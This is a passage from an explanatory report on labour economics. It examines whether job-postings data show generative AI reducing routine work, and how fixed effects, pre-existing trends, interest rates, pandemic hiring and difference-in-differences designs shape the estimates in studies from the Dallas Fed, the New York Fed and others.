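Adopters also employ a growing proportion of senior staff. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that senior employment had been growing faster at adopting firms since 2015, and that this trend did not change after 2022. Junior employment had moved in parallel in both groups of firms until then. Revelio Labs, which identifies adopters in a similar way, reports that headcount has grown 27% more at adopting firms than at other firms since October 2022 (31% more for senior staff and 6% more for junior staff). Adopters were growing faster even before they adopted AI, so they may have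 been taking a rising share of job postings anyway.

Adopters also differ from other firms by sector. Many early AI requirements were for technical jobs, and technology firms hired heavily after the pandemic and then cut back. Hosseini and Lichtinger list this swing in hiring, along with the rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023, among the events that could affect adopters differently from other firms.

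### What fixed effects remove

Firm fixed effects account for these lasting differences by comparing each firm only with itself. In the original example, firm A mentions routine tasks in 50% of its postings in both years and firm B in 20%, so the estimated change is zero, which is correct. If firm A's rate falls to 45% and the two firms together post 100 advertisements in each year, a regression with firm fixed effects gives a fall of 2.2 points, which is an average of firm A's five-point fall and firm B's lack of change, with slightly more weight on firm B.

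Firm fixed effects alone don't remove the effect of a firm changing which jobs it advertises. If all 1,000 postings in the first section's example of clerks and financial managers came from one firm, its routine mention rate would still fall by 14 points when it halved its clerk postings and advertised more manager jobs. Fixed effects for each combination of firm and occupation solve this problem because they compare a firm's clerk advertisements only with its own earlier clerk advertisements. Gulati and colleagues also included the detailed role type in the combination.

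| Fixed effects for | Remove | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm | Lasting differences between firms, such as size or sector | Shifts between occupations at the same firm, and anything that changes at the firm over time |
| Each combination of firm and occupation | Also lasting differences between a firm's occupations, and shifts of hiring between them | Shifts between branches or levels of seniority, and offshoring, new software or new wording that arrives with AI |
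| Each firm in each quarter | Anything that affects the whole firm equally in that quarter | Changes that affect some of its jobs more than others |

Hosseini and Lichtinger used fixed effects for each firm in each quarter to compare junior with senior employment at the same firm, which removes the effect of a bad quarter that affects both groups equally. They also included fixed effects for each combination of industry, quarter and seniority level, which account for events such as a slump in junior hiring across the technology sector. But if a firm moves its junior clerical work abroad in the same year that it adopts AI, neither set of fixed effects accounts for that move. A study of routine tasks could similarly compare routine with nonroutine jobs at the same firm.

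Firm fixed effects remove a constant gap between adopters and other firms, but not a gap that widens every year. Adopters' senior employment was growing faster than other firms' long before ChatGPT. If adopters' advertisements were also becoming less routine during those years, the estimated effect of AI in a regression with firm fixed effects would include the continuation of that trend unless the researcher controlled for it separately.

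Fixed effects also limit which firms can affect the estimate. A small firm that advertises for one clerk in four years gives no comparison over time, and neither does a start-up that first posts a job in 2024. The results therefore mostly describe employers that advertise the same job repeatedly, and these tend to be large. If new firms use AI from the start and never advertise for data entry, a study with firm fixed effects will miss them.

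For the same reason, such a study may leave out an effect of AI. Suppose firm B took firm A's customers because AI had made its service cheaper. AI would then have caused the whole nine-point fall without leading any firm to rewrite an advertisement. The composition effect can include shifts in hiring caused by AI as well as those caused by interest rates. This omission matters more for whether AI reduces demand for routine work overall than for whether employers remove routine tasks from jobs they still advertise.

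### Firms that stayed in the data

In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, Dallas Fed economists Dodini and Smith tested whether new and closing firms explain the decline in postings for AI-exposed occupations in Texas. Within the same industry, they found that occupations whose share of tasks AI can automate was ten percentage points higher had about 8% fewer postings by early 2025. They then repeated the analysis using only firms that had posted jobs throughout the period. The more exposed of these firms had cut their postings by 5% to 6% by mid-2024 and by 8% to 9% by early 2026, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result for occupations.

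The entry and exit of firms is therefore unlikely to explain the fall in Texas postings. But restricting the data to surviving firms wouldn't by itself fix the problem in the two-firm example, because both firms survive.

Dodini and Smith also found that after ChatGPT came out, firms whose earlier vacancies had been ten points more exposed advertised jobs with two points fewer automatable tasks. The study's exposure scores are fixed for each occupation, so the drop reflects a change in which occupations these firms advertised, like the move from clerks to managers above. It doesn't show whether the firms' clerk advertisements lost any tasks.

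Evidence from other countries also suggests that firms are changing which jobs they advertise. LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution* summarises a working paper by Faezeh Khosravi and Elaine Liu on 77.8 million postings from 186 countries. After ChatGPT's release, the most exposed employers reduced the share of roles that are easiest to automate and advertised more nonroutine ones, but didn't necessarily post fewer jobs. LinkUp supplied the data and has an interest in publicising such results, though the finding is similar to the one from Texas.

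Firm fixed effects can leave other explanations open, as in Liu and Webber's study of just over a million US firms. They followed the firms month by month and measured adoption as the share of a firm's earlier postings that asked for AI or machine learning skills. Firms posted slightly more jobs in the month after that share rose, but the link weakened with time and had disappeared after a year. The fixed effects rule out the explanation that firms interested in AI always recruit heavily, but a firm having a good year could still expand its AI work and the rest of its hiring together. Liu and Webber doubt that AI caused the extra postings.

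## Was routine work already declining before generative AI?

Routine work was declining in the United States and West Germany for decades before ChatGPT, and much of the decline happened within occupations. The pace varied widely, so researchers can't project the old trend forward and treat any difference as the effect of AI. Hiring for the jobs most exposed to generative AI had also begun to fall months before ChatGPT came out.

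### Shifts between occupations, 1960 to 1998

Autor and colleagues measured the long decline with the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the predecessor of O*NET. Government examiners observed people at work and rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 characteristics. The economists chose one rating for each kind of task. They measured routine cognitive work by how far a job requires people to keep to set limits, tolerances or standards, and routine manual work by finger dexterity. They combined the ratings with data on how many people held each job between 1960 and 1998.

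The ratings have no natural unit, so Autor and colleagues expressed them as positions in the 1960 ranking of jobs, with the 1960 average at the 50th centile. From 1970 to 1998, the average fell by 8.7 centiles for routine cognitive work and 4.3 for routine manual work, because employment moved to occupations that needed less of both. The average rose by 6.8 centiles for analytic work and 11.5 for work that involves directing and dealing with people. But both kinds of routine work had grown during the 1960s, and by 1998 routine manual work was less than one centile below its 1960 level.

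Autor and colleagues attributed the shift to computers and checked this by comparing industries. In the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, industries that adopted computers faster also moved away from routine tasks faster. There was no significant link in the 1960s, when few workplaces had computers. A link in that decade would have suggested that these industries were already changing for some other reason. But the result for routine cognitive work depends on which rating is used. With a composite of several ratings, the link with computers was significant only in the 1990s.

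### Changes within occupations

These trends use the 1977 ratings throughout, so they leave out changes within occupations. To look for these changes, Autor and colleagues compared the 1977 and 1991 ratings of the same occupations. Routine cognitive work fell more in occupations where computer use had grown faster, but routine manual work showed no such link.

For example, a 1976 government careers guide described secretaries' work as typing, shorthand and dealing with callers. The 2000 edition described them as training new staff, doing research on the internet and taking over duties from managers. The ratings are a rough guide to such changes, since examiners reassessed occupations covering only 73% of employment and chose them partly because they expected the work to have changed.

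Workers' own reports give more direct evidence. In *Technical change, job tasks, and rising educational demands*, Spitz-Oener (2006) used surveys of West German workers that began in 1979. She found that occupations had come to require more complex skills, and that the change was greatest in those that computerised fastest. Changes in the content of occupations accounted for about 36% of the rise in workers' education levels.

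Job advertisements cover a longer period. Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (*The Evolution of Work in the United States*, 2019) analysed 7.8 million advertisements from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe*. They counted words for five kinds of task, based on Spitz-Oener's categories. Their list for routine cognitive tasks started with words such as "bookkeeping", "calculate" and "correcting", and a program added others that appear in similar contexts. Advertisements for payroll clerks, billing clerks and bookkeepers used these words most often, so the measure captures the kind of work an accounts clerk does.

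| | Routine cognitive mentions per 1,000 words | Routine manual mentions per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Level in 1950 | 1.89 | 0.97 |
| Change in the 1950s | −0.69 | −0.25 |
| Change in the 1960s | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| Change in the 1970s | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Change in the 1980s | +0.03 | −0.27 |
| Change in the 1990s | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Level in 2000 | 0.85 | 0.06 |

Mentions of routine cognitive tasks more than halved in 50 years, and mentions of routine manual tasks almost disappeared. Mentions of analytic tasks such as research and design roughly doubled.

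Most of this change took place within occupations. Atalay and colleagues held the mix of occupations at its 1950 level and let only the advertisements change, much as in the decompositions in the previous section. Across the five kinds of task, change within occupations accounted for 88% of the total. The figure was also 88% when they used individual job titles, a much finer division. For routine cognitive tasks alone, 86% of the decline occurred within job titles. Atalay and colleagues also point out that in Spitz-Oener's German surveys, nearly all the change in tasks between 1979 and 1999 occurred within occupations.

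The newspaper study has some of the same weaknesses as studies of online postings. Atalay and colleagues did not follow individual employers, so part of the change within job titles could come from a changing mix of firms. Two of the newspapers are local to New York and Boston, although online advertisements from those cities in the 2010s differed only slightly from those elsewhere. The original list of routine words also left out "data entry". If the program did not add it, the count would miss a routine task that spread as older clerical tasks declined, and the measured fall in routine work would be too large.

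The timing of the decline is harder to explain. In the newspaper job ads, 90% of the fall in mentions of routine cognitive tasks came before 1970, when few offices had computers. Autor and colleagues found that routine work grew in the 1960s and fell later. Both results could be right, because the newspaper figures mostly reflect changes within occupations, while Autor and colleagues' figures reflect shifts in employment between them. But the two studies also disagree about those shifts. When Atalay and colleagues repeated Autor and colleagues' 2003 calculation with their own measures, they found a shift of 7.5 centiles towards routine cognitive occupations between 1960 and 2000. The 2003 study had found a shift of 5.6 centiles away from them between 1960 and 1998. The evidence that occupations became less routine is therefore stronger than the evidence about when this began or how much of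 it computers caused.

### Recessions and earlier AI

Recessions may speed up the decline. Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, compared online job advertisements across US metropolitan areas after the recession of 2007 to 2009. Employers in the hardest-hit areas raised their skill requirements more than employers elsewhere, and the difference lasted through at least the end of 2015. It was largest in routine cognitive occupations. They argue that the recession pushed firms to reorganise around technology that replaces routine work. Employers can also be choosier when many people are looking for work, but this effect should have faded as unemployment fell, so it probably doesn't explain why the difference lasted.

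The hiring slowdown that began in 2022 was milder but could have had a similar effect. A firm that replaces only half of the clerks who leave has a reason to reconsider the work of those who remain, and it may automate invoice entry with software that doesn't use generative AI.

Earlier forms of AI may also have contributed to the decline. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo (2022) studied US job postings from 2010 to 2018 and identified establishments whose work overlapped with what AI could do at the time. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger's summary, the more exposed establishments hired less, but the effects on whole occupations and industries were too small to detect. The 2022 paper also found that exposed establishments changed the skills they asked for in the jobs they still advertised. A researcher who found the same pattern in 2024 might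 attribute it to ChatGPT, although it had already appeared by 2018.

The OECD's *How is AI changing the way workers perform their jobs* summarises a similar study by Green (2024) of job postings in ten countries. The data come from Lightcast, and the exposure scores compare an occupation's tasks with advances in AI that predate ChatGPT. To focus on people who might use AI rather than build it, Green excluded postings that asked for AI skills. In workplaces more exposed to AI, the share of postings asking for management, business, digital or cognitive skills fell by just over three percentage points relative to less exposed workplaces. Business skills include clerical skills, so this group covers some routine office work. The average workplace posted about 20 vacancies, and the OECD describes the change as roughly one fewer vacancy per workplace asking for these skills.

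The result averages countries with different starting dates. The comparison begins in 2012–2013 for the United States, Britain and Canada and in 2018–2019 for the seven other countries, and it ends in 2021–2022 for all of them. The OECD calls this a change "over the past decade", but for most of the countries the comparison covers about three years, including part of the pandemic.

Over the study period, demand for business and management skills rose by about 8% in highly exposed occupations, and it also rose in less exposed ones. An increase across the whole economy can therefore hide a relative decline in the workplaces most exposed to AI. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of the period, so generative AI can explain very little of that decline.

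### How a trend can look like an effect of AI

Suppose that 40% of job postings in exposed occupations mention a routine task in 2019, and that this share falls by one percentage point a year for reasons unrelated to AI. In less exposed occupations, the share starts at 20% and falls by 0.4 points a year.

| Share of postings that mention a routine task | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Average 2019–2022 | Average 2023–2025 | Change |
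|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 40% | 39% | 38% | 37% | 36% | 35% | 34% | 38.5% | 35% | −3.5 points |
| Less exposed occupations | 20% | 19.6% | 19.2% | 18.8% | 18.4% | 18% | 17.6% | 19.4% | 18% | −1.4 points |

A comparison of the years before and after ChatGPT shows the routine share falling by 3.5 points in the exposed occupations, even though AI had no effect. A correlation is just as misleading. Any series that rises by the same amount each year, whether the number of AI skill mentions or the calendar year, has a correlation of exactly −1 with the routine share.

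Comparing the two groups removes only the part of the trend they share. The difference between their changes is −3.5 − (−1.4) = −2.1 points. This looks like an effect of AI, but it is the difference between the groups' yearly trends (0.6 points) multiplied by the 3.5 years between the midpoints of the two periods. Adding earlier years makes the false effect larger because they move the midpoints further apart. If the same trends went back to 2015 and the researcher included those years, the false effect would be −3.3 points.

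One remedy is to estimate each group's trend before ChatGPT and measure how far later values depart from it. In the example, the trend predicts an average of 35% for the exposed occupations in 2023–2025, which matches the data, so the estimated effect is zero. If the average had been 33%, the estimate would be two points, compared with 5.5 in the before-and-after comparison.

Projecting the earlier trend forward works only if the trend would have continued at the same rate. In the newspaper figures, a projection made in 1970 from the previous 20 years would have put routine cognitive mentions at zero by about 1990. Instead, the decline almost stopped, and there were still 0.87 mentions per 1,000 words in 1990. Compared with that projection, whatever happened after 1970 would appear to have saved a great deal of routine work. Conversely, if the decline speeds up for a reason other than AI,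 such as a recession, the extra fall will look like an effect of AI.

Recent studies of tasks in job postings have too little data from before ChatGPT to estimate a trend well. Wang and colleagues' data begin in January 2021. For part of their task analysis, Hosseini and Lichtinger compare postings since 2023 with those from the third quarter of 2021 to the end of 2022. Six quarters are too few to distinguish a long decline from a temporary change, and these six include both a hiring boom and the start of a slowdown.

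### Hiring fell before ChatGPT

Between 2020 and 2023, employers went through pandemic closures, a surge in hiring, a shift to remote work and a steep rise in interest rates. Any of these could have affected exposed occupations differently from others, even without a long-run trend.

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) examined more than 238 million US job postings that Lightcast collected from September 2019 to August 2025. Both work for Google, which sells AI products. They divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using Eloundou and colleagues' β index. Postings in the most exposed group peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. ChatGPT came out at the end of November, so it cannot have caused the first seven months of the fall.

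They also doubt that firms could have reorganised their work in the months after the launch. OpenAI did not let other companies build the technology into their own software until March 2023. Even in the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 10% of the largest US firms planned to use AI to produce goods or services within the following six months.

Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have cut hiring early because they expected AI to automate the work later, and because slowing hiring costs less than dismissing people. Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors began to rise steeply in late 2022 and had tripled by the second quarter of 2023. Such expectations could therefore explain why hiring fell in early 2023, but not why it had already fallen in spring 2022.

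Employment usually falls some time after hiring does, so employment data can make a decline seem to start closer to ChatGPT's release than it did. Iscenko and Curto Millet give the example of an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 that stops hiring for a year but dismisses nobody. By the end of the year it has no 22-year-olds, so its 22-to-25 age group is 25% smaller. Other age groups stay the same size because younger workers have aged into them. A general hiring freeze can therefore look like a loss of jobs for young people in particular. Job postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

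Frank finds a similar sequence in unemployment records. He combined monthly unemployment insurance claims with employment figures to estimate the risk of unemployment in each occupation and state. The risk in the most exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's launch. Computing and mathematical occupations had the largest increase, which also began before the launch and then flattened.

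Office and administrative support, which includes accounts clerks, was the one exception. Its unemployment risk rose in the quarter after ChatGPT came out, but the increase disappears when Frank leaves out Connecticut, so it probably comes from something particular to that state's figures. In a few states, including California and Washington, unemployment risk in computing rose after the launch, and AI may have had an effect there.

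The rise in unemployment risk also started from an unusually low point in early 2022, after the pandemic spike had passed. Later levels were close to those before the pandemic, so some of the apparent deterioration may have been a return to normal.

The same problem affects counts of job postings. Suppose an occupation had 100 postings a month in 2019, 150 in April 2022, 120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 100 in 2025. Postings have fallen by a third since April 2022 and by a sixth since November 2022, but they haven't fallen since 2019. All three figures are correct, and which one to use depends on what hiring would have been without the boom.

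*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, suggests that the gap in postings between more and less exposed occupations began to open even earlier, before 2022. This doesn't contradict the peak in spring 2022, because postings in both groups can rise while one rises faster. The post also uses a different measure, based on how people use Claude. If the gap did open before 2022, the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022 cannot have started it either, although higher rates may have widened it.

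### Can interest rates explain the fall?

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, the same month that job postings for the most exposed occupations began to peak. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that the two are linked. They describe information, finance, and professional and technical services as the sectors most sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty. About 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations are in these sectors, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed.

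They also point to early 2020, when postings for exposed occupations fell more than other postings, although generative AI could not have been the cause. This is good evidence that hiring for these jobs can react strongly to a shock, but the pandemic was a different kind of shock from a rise in interest rates. In Frank's data, workers in exposed occupations had a lower risk of unemployment than others in 2020 and 2021, and the gap widened, probably because they could work from home. Employers seem to have stopped advertising these jobs while keeping the people who already had them.

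Iscenko and Curto Millet were responding to a study of payroll records by three Stanford economists that found a relative decline in young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that exposed occupations are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for instance, depends heavily on borrowing but has little exposure to AI. They also split occupations at the median sensitivity to interest rates. In both halves, employment of young workers fell more than average in the occupations most exposed to AI.

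Both sides rely on a 2020 study by Gregor Zens and colleagues, which estimated how interest rates affect employment in different occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that workers whose tasks are easy to automate suffer more when rates rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared its estimates with Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. The two results are compatible if "easy to automate" refers largely to routine work, since many routine jobs, especially manual ones, have low exposure to generative AI. In that case, interest rates could be a weak explanation for the decline in AI-exposed jobs but a stronger one for a decline in routine jobs.

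The choice of data may also explain part of the disagreement. Construction jobs are underrepresented in online postings, including Lightcast's, according to the Dallas Fed. Leaving out many of the jobs that depend most on interest rates could make the less exposed group look steadier in postings than in payroll records.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates of interest-rate sensitivity in their test cover broader occupational groups than the exposure scores do and are not specific to young workers. When they control for everything that affects a whole firm in a given month, the decline among the most exposed young workers becomes noticeable only in 2024. They conclude that other factors caused at least part of the earlier fall.

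Hosseini and Lichtinger tested a version of the interest-rate explanation that concerns firms. If firms that later adopted generative AI had always reacted more strongly to interest rates, their employment would have fallen relative to other firms' in 2022 and 2023 without any help from AI. The researchers looked at how firms had reacted to earlier changes in monetary policy, using data from 2015 to 2021. They estimated

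growth in employment in the next quarter = β × (adopter × policy surprise) + firm and quarter fixed effects

A policy surprise is the part of a central bank announcement that financial markets did not expect, measured from price movements around the announcement. Surprises are useful because ordinary rate changes usually respond to the state of the economy, which also affects hiring directly. The coefficient β measures how much more strongly adopters react than other firms, so a negative value would mean that adopters shrink more after an unexpected rate rise.

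After a monetary tightening, total employment grew slightly more at AI adopters than at other firms (estimate 0.046, standard error 0.020). The difference for junior employment was indistinguishable from zero (0.018, standard error 0.025). Estimates up to eight quarters ahead also did not support the interest-rate explanation. These results fit earlier research showing that large firms, which are more likely to adopt AI, react less to monetary policy.

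The test makes it less likely that interest rates explain the gap between adopters and other firms. However, it assumes that firms reacted to the 2022 and 2023 rate increases as they had to smaller changes in earlier years. It also measures the number of employees, not the content of their jobs. A firm could keep hiring when rates rise but respond to higher costs by removing routine tasks from its clerks' jobs.

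The comparisons within industries described in the previous section also help. They remove the effect of a slump that affects a whole industry equally, but not the effect of a rise in interest rates that affects some of its jobs more than others, as in the example of the mortgage processors.

### Pandemic hiring and remote work

Technology firms are overrepresented among adopters of generative AI, so the swing in their hiring described in the previous section could be mistaken for an effect of AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger argue that this swing does not explain their results, because before ChatGPT's release junior employment had not grown faster at adopting firms than at other firms.

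Their figures for exposed occupations are less conclusive. From 2018 to late 2022, adopting firms expanded junior employment in highly exposed occupations faster than in less exposed ones, and this gap grew by about 15% relative to other firms. About half of that gain had disappeared by early 2025, as might happen after a hiring boom. Senior employment in the same occupations kept growing, which is hard to explain with a general slump in technology. But Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that junior hiring often falls first in a slowdown, so this difference does not show whether AI or a slowdown caused the decline.

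The hiring boom could also have changed the wording of advertisements. When applicants were scarce in 2021, a firm might have advertised for an accounts clerk who could enter invoices and learn the rest on the job. Two years later, with more applicants to choose from, it might have asked for someone who could also analyse spending. The routine share of the listed tasks would fall even if the clerk's work stayed the same. Comparing 2023 with 2019 as well as 2021 would help to detect this, because the 2019 advertisements predate the shortage of applicants.

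Remote work may have had a more lasting effect on routine office jobs. A firm that learned in 2020 that its clerks could enter invoices from home may later have moved that work abroad. Job postings from the countries that receive the work could help separate offshoring from automation. If employers there advertised more invoice-entry jobs while US employers advertised fewer, the work probably moved. If postings fell in both places, automation is the more likely cause, though not necessarily generative AI.

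## Have postings fallen more in occupations exposed to generative AI?

Several studies find that, since ChatGPT's release, job postings have fallen more in occupations exposed to generative AI than in others. Estimates of the gap in the United States range from almost zero to 18%, and economists disagree about whether it opened before or after the release. All these studies count postings, so they mostly measure shifts in hiring between occupations.

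### Difference-in-differences

Most of the researchers use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that an event affected with the change in a group it affected less. For job postings, a typical equation is

log(postings) = occupation effect + month effect + β × (exposure × after) + error

Exposure is a fixed score for each occupation, and "after" is 1 from December 2022 and 0 before. The occupation and month fixed effects, like those described earlier, remove lasting differences between occupations and changes common to all of them. The coefficient β measures the extra change in postings that goes with exposure. Taking logarithms makes this a proportional change, so researchers can compare large occupations with small ones.

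Suppose monthly job postings for accounts clerks fall from 1,000 before the release to 700 afterwards, while postings for electricians fall from 500 to 450. Electrician postings fell by 10%. If clerk postings had fallen at the same rate, there would have been 900, so the actual 700 is 22% lower. If clerks have an exposure score of 0.6 and electricians 0.1, β is about −0.5, which means roughly 5% fewer postings for each 0.1 increase in exposure.

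The figure of 900 depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which is that without generative AI, postings for the two occupations would have changed by the same proportion. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but researchers can check whether the two moved together in earlier years. An event study does this by estimating a separate β for each month or quarter, measured against a reference period just before ChatGPT's release. Suppose there were 2.4 times as many clerk postings as electrician postings in 2021, but only twice as many in the reference period, the third quarter of 2022. The estimate for 2021 would be about +20%. Clerk postings would already have been falling relative to electrician postings before the release, so part of the 22% fall would probably have happened anyway.

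Passing this test supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. Estimates for earlier quarters may be indistinguishable from zero only because they are imprecise, and postings that followed similar trends across occupations in calm years can diverge when interest rates rise.

### Degrees of exposure and a single starting date

Comparing more exposed occupations with less exposed ones requires a stronger assumption than comparing exposed occupations with unexposed ones. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) points out that comparing groups with different levels of exposure mixes the effect of extra exposure with differences in how the groups would react to the same exposure.

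Suppose postings fall by 20% for accounts clerks, who have an exposure score of 0.6, and don't fall at all for teachers, who score 0.4. A researcher would conclude that an extra 0.2 of exposure reduces postings by 20%. But clerk postings might have fallen by 15% even at a score of 0.4, because employers can manage without a clerk more easily than without a teacher. The extra exposure would then account for only about five percentage points of the fall. An event study can't detect this problem, because no occupation was exposed to ChatGPT before its release.

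The single coefficient can also combine two different comparisons. When units receive a treatment at different times and in different doses, the usual regression averages a comparison of treated with untreated units and a comparison of higher with lower doses (Yu 2026, *Two Margins in Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*). In Yu's application to hydraulic fracturing, the comparison between doses passed the test for similar trends before treatment. The comparison with untreated units failed it, and the regression relied mainly on that comparison. AI exposure scores could raise a similar problem, since some give a zero to many occupations and others to very few.

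The equation also assumes that AI reached every occupation on the same date. Frank argues that ChatGPT's release suddenly raised public awareness of AI but not the abilities of the models, which were already improving and have since improved faster. The length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 onwards, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Employers may also have reacted to what they expected AI to do later.

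If the effect grows gradually, the estimate depends on when the data end. If AI had no effect on clerk postings in 2023 but cut them by 5% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, the average cut would be zero in a study ending in 2023, 2.5% in one ending in 2024 and almost 7% in one ending in 2025.

Using the same date for all occupations can also lead researchers to attribute the effects of other events in 2022 to ChatGPT. In Frank's data on unemployment risk, exposure had a large and highly significant effect after ChatGPT's release. The effect was no longer significant when the regression allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently.

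### Jobs that AI may replace and jobs it may help

Liu, Wang and Yu (2025), in *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, analysed 285 million US job postings that Lightcast collected from the start of 2018 to mid-2025. They argue that exposure scores group together jobs in which AI replaces workers and jobs in which it helps them, so they also scored each occupation for "substitution vulnerability", or how likely employers are in practice to replace its workers with AI. An accounts clerk and a financial analyst might have similar exposure, but the clerk might be much easier to replace.

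Among occupations with similar exposure, postings for the more vulnerable half fell by an average of 12% relative to the less vulnerable half. The gap grew from 6% in the first year after ChatGPT's release to 18% in the third, as one would expect if the spread of AI were responsible. Declines reached 40% in administrative support and 30% in professional services. They were larger than average for jobs that don't require an advanced degree (18%) or extensive experience (20%).

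Vulnerable occupations probably include many routine office jobs, which might have been shrinking anyway. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in trends before the release, which is evidence against that explanation. However, the pandemic makes a steady trend hard to see in the years they studied.

Zakerinia, Chen and Srinivasan (2025), in *Displacement or Complementarity?*, made a similar distinction. According to the Harvard Business School article *Enhance or Eliminate?* (2026), they had ChatGPT classify more than 19,000 tasks in over 900 occupations by whether generative AI could automate them. They classed occupations with many structured and repetitive tasks as prone to automation, and occupations that combined tasks AI could do with tasks that needed a person as prone to augmentation.

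In US job postings from 2019 to March 2025, demand fell by 13% in automation-prone occupations and rose by 20% in augmentation-prone ones after ChatGPT's release. The largest reductions were in finance and technology. The rise is harder to attribute to AI than the fall, because augmentation-prone occupations include microbiologists and clinical neuropsychologists, and demand for laboratory and health staff may have grown for other reasons.

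If both results are right, a study that ranks occupations by exposure alone could find almost no change in postings. Suppose half of the exposed occupations lost 13% of their postings and the other half gained 20%. The average would rise by only 3.5%.

### Two studies using Anthropic's scores

Economists at two regional Federal Reserve banks used Lightcast postings and scores based on how people use Claude, but reached different conclusions.

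Dodini and Smith compared occupations within the same industry. By early 2025, Texas postings had fallen by about 8% for every additional ten percentage points of tasks that AI could automate. The fall was already 5% by the end of 2023, and results for the whole country were similar. Ten points is a large difference on this scale. Even for medical records technicians, who spend much of their time compiling and coding records, the share is nearly 5%, which implies that their postings fell about 4% relative to those for a job with no automatable tasks.

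Dodini and Smith also estimate that AI automation reduced all online postings in Texas by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. Difference-in-differences measures only relative changes, so it can't establish a total like this without a further assumption. Suppose a firm usually advertises ten clerk jobs and ten technician jobs, and AI leads it to replace two of the clerk vacancies with technician vacancies. Clerk postings fall by 20%, or by 33% relative to technician postings, but the total stays the same.

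The Federal Reserve found in March 2026 that AI did not appear to be driving the national slowdown in postings, even modestly. It looked at total postings by firm and industry, and suggested that firms may have offset losses in some occupations by hiring for other priorities. However, an effect of about 2% would be hard to detect among everything else that changed hiring in those years.

The New York Fed's post on Liberty Street Economics compares job postings from 2018 to 2025 in occupations that score at least 0.2 on Anthropic's exposure scale, which runs from 0 to 1, with postings in all other occupations. The economists weighted each occupation by its vacancies in 2019 and used the third quarter of 2022 as the reference period. If AI were responsible, they would expect estimates near zero before that quarter and a lasting gap afterwards. The gap began to open before 2022, showed no clear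 break after ChatGPT's release and stopped widening after 2023. Junior and senior postings within exposed occupations also moved broadly in parallel. The economists conclude that AI may have contributed to the hiring slowdown but was not its main cause.

Dodini and Smith don't discuss whether the gap they measured began to open before the release. If it did, as in the New York Fed's national data, their 8% includes some of that earlier change. But the New York Fed economists didn't compare occupations within the same industry, so the early gap in their data may partly reflect a slowdown in particular industries.

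### A result close to zero

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found no significant effect of generative AI on postings. They applied the difference-in-differences equation to monthly Lightcast data for 85 groups of occupations, from February 2021 to February 2025. They measured exposure with Eloundou and colleagues' index and converted it into predicted adoption using their own survey of about 25,000 US workers.

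An increase of ten percentage points in predicted adoption was associated with 2.7% fewer postings. The standard error was also 2.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 8% to a small rise. In the survey, adoption rises by about 3.4 points for each ten points of exposure, so the estimated fall in postings is 0.9% per ten points of exposure.

Hartley and colleagues repeated the analysis with Anthropic's exposure score. The estimated fall in postings grew to 11% per ten points of predicted adoption, or about 3% per ten points of exposure, and was significant at the 1% level. They are reluctant to treat this as an effect of AI because the score is based on actual use. Firms that already need to cut labour costs may push their staff to use AI, so weak hiring could lead to AI use rather than the reverse. This is a reasonable objection to the score, but it doesn't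 justify their conclusion that the null results hold with an alternative exposure measure, since the fall in postings is significant with this one.

Their simplest comparison also differs less from the other studies than it seems to. Postings fell about 4% more in the most exposed quarter of occupations than in the least exposed quarter. This difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% margin of error extends to about 11%, close to Liu and colleagues' estimate of 12%.

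Two other features of the study limit what it can detect. The data begin in February 2021, so the period before ChatGPT is almost entirely the hiring boom and its aftermath. Hartley and colleagues tested for earlier differences in trends using data on layoffs, not postings. The study also probably overstates adoption among accounts clerks, because workers in office and administrative jobs use generative AI less than their exposure predicts.

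### Data from 2026

Coface, a French credit insurer, and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs publish an indicator based on vacancies registered with France Travail, the public employment service. Gibson (2026), in *AI and employment*, reports its results for the third quarter of 2026. Since the third quarter of 2022, growth in vacancies was 12.4% lower for each additional ten points of exposure, compared with less exposed occupations in the same sector. The equivalent figures were 10.8% in Germany and 10.2% in Sweden.

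In France, there was no statistically significant relationship between exposure to generative AI and job postings before ChatGPT's release. A decline in postings for exposed occupations emerged in the third quarter of 2023 and has since grown. Vacancies in accounting and management, sales, law and several other office fields were 20% to 35% below the level expected from trends in their sectors. Industrial trades, healthcare and cleaning showed no significant decline. The gap was about as large for jobs requiring more than four years' experience as for those requiring less than one.

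The researchers behind the indicator say it can't isolate the contribution of AI. The gap opened after the release and kept growing as AI spread, so its timing fits an effect of AI better than the New York Fed's results do. But Coface and the Observatory score exposure differently from Anthropic. They break tasks into elementary actions, score how far AI could automate each one and project the results to later stages of the technology. Ten points on their scale may therefore represent a larger or smaller difference than ten points on Anthropic's.

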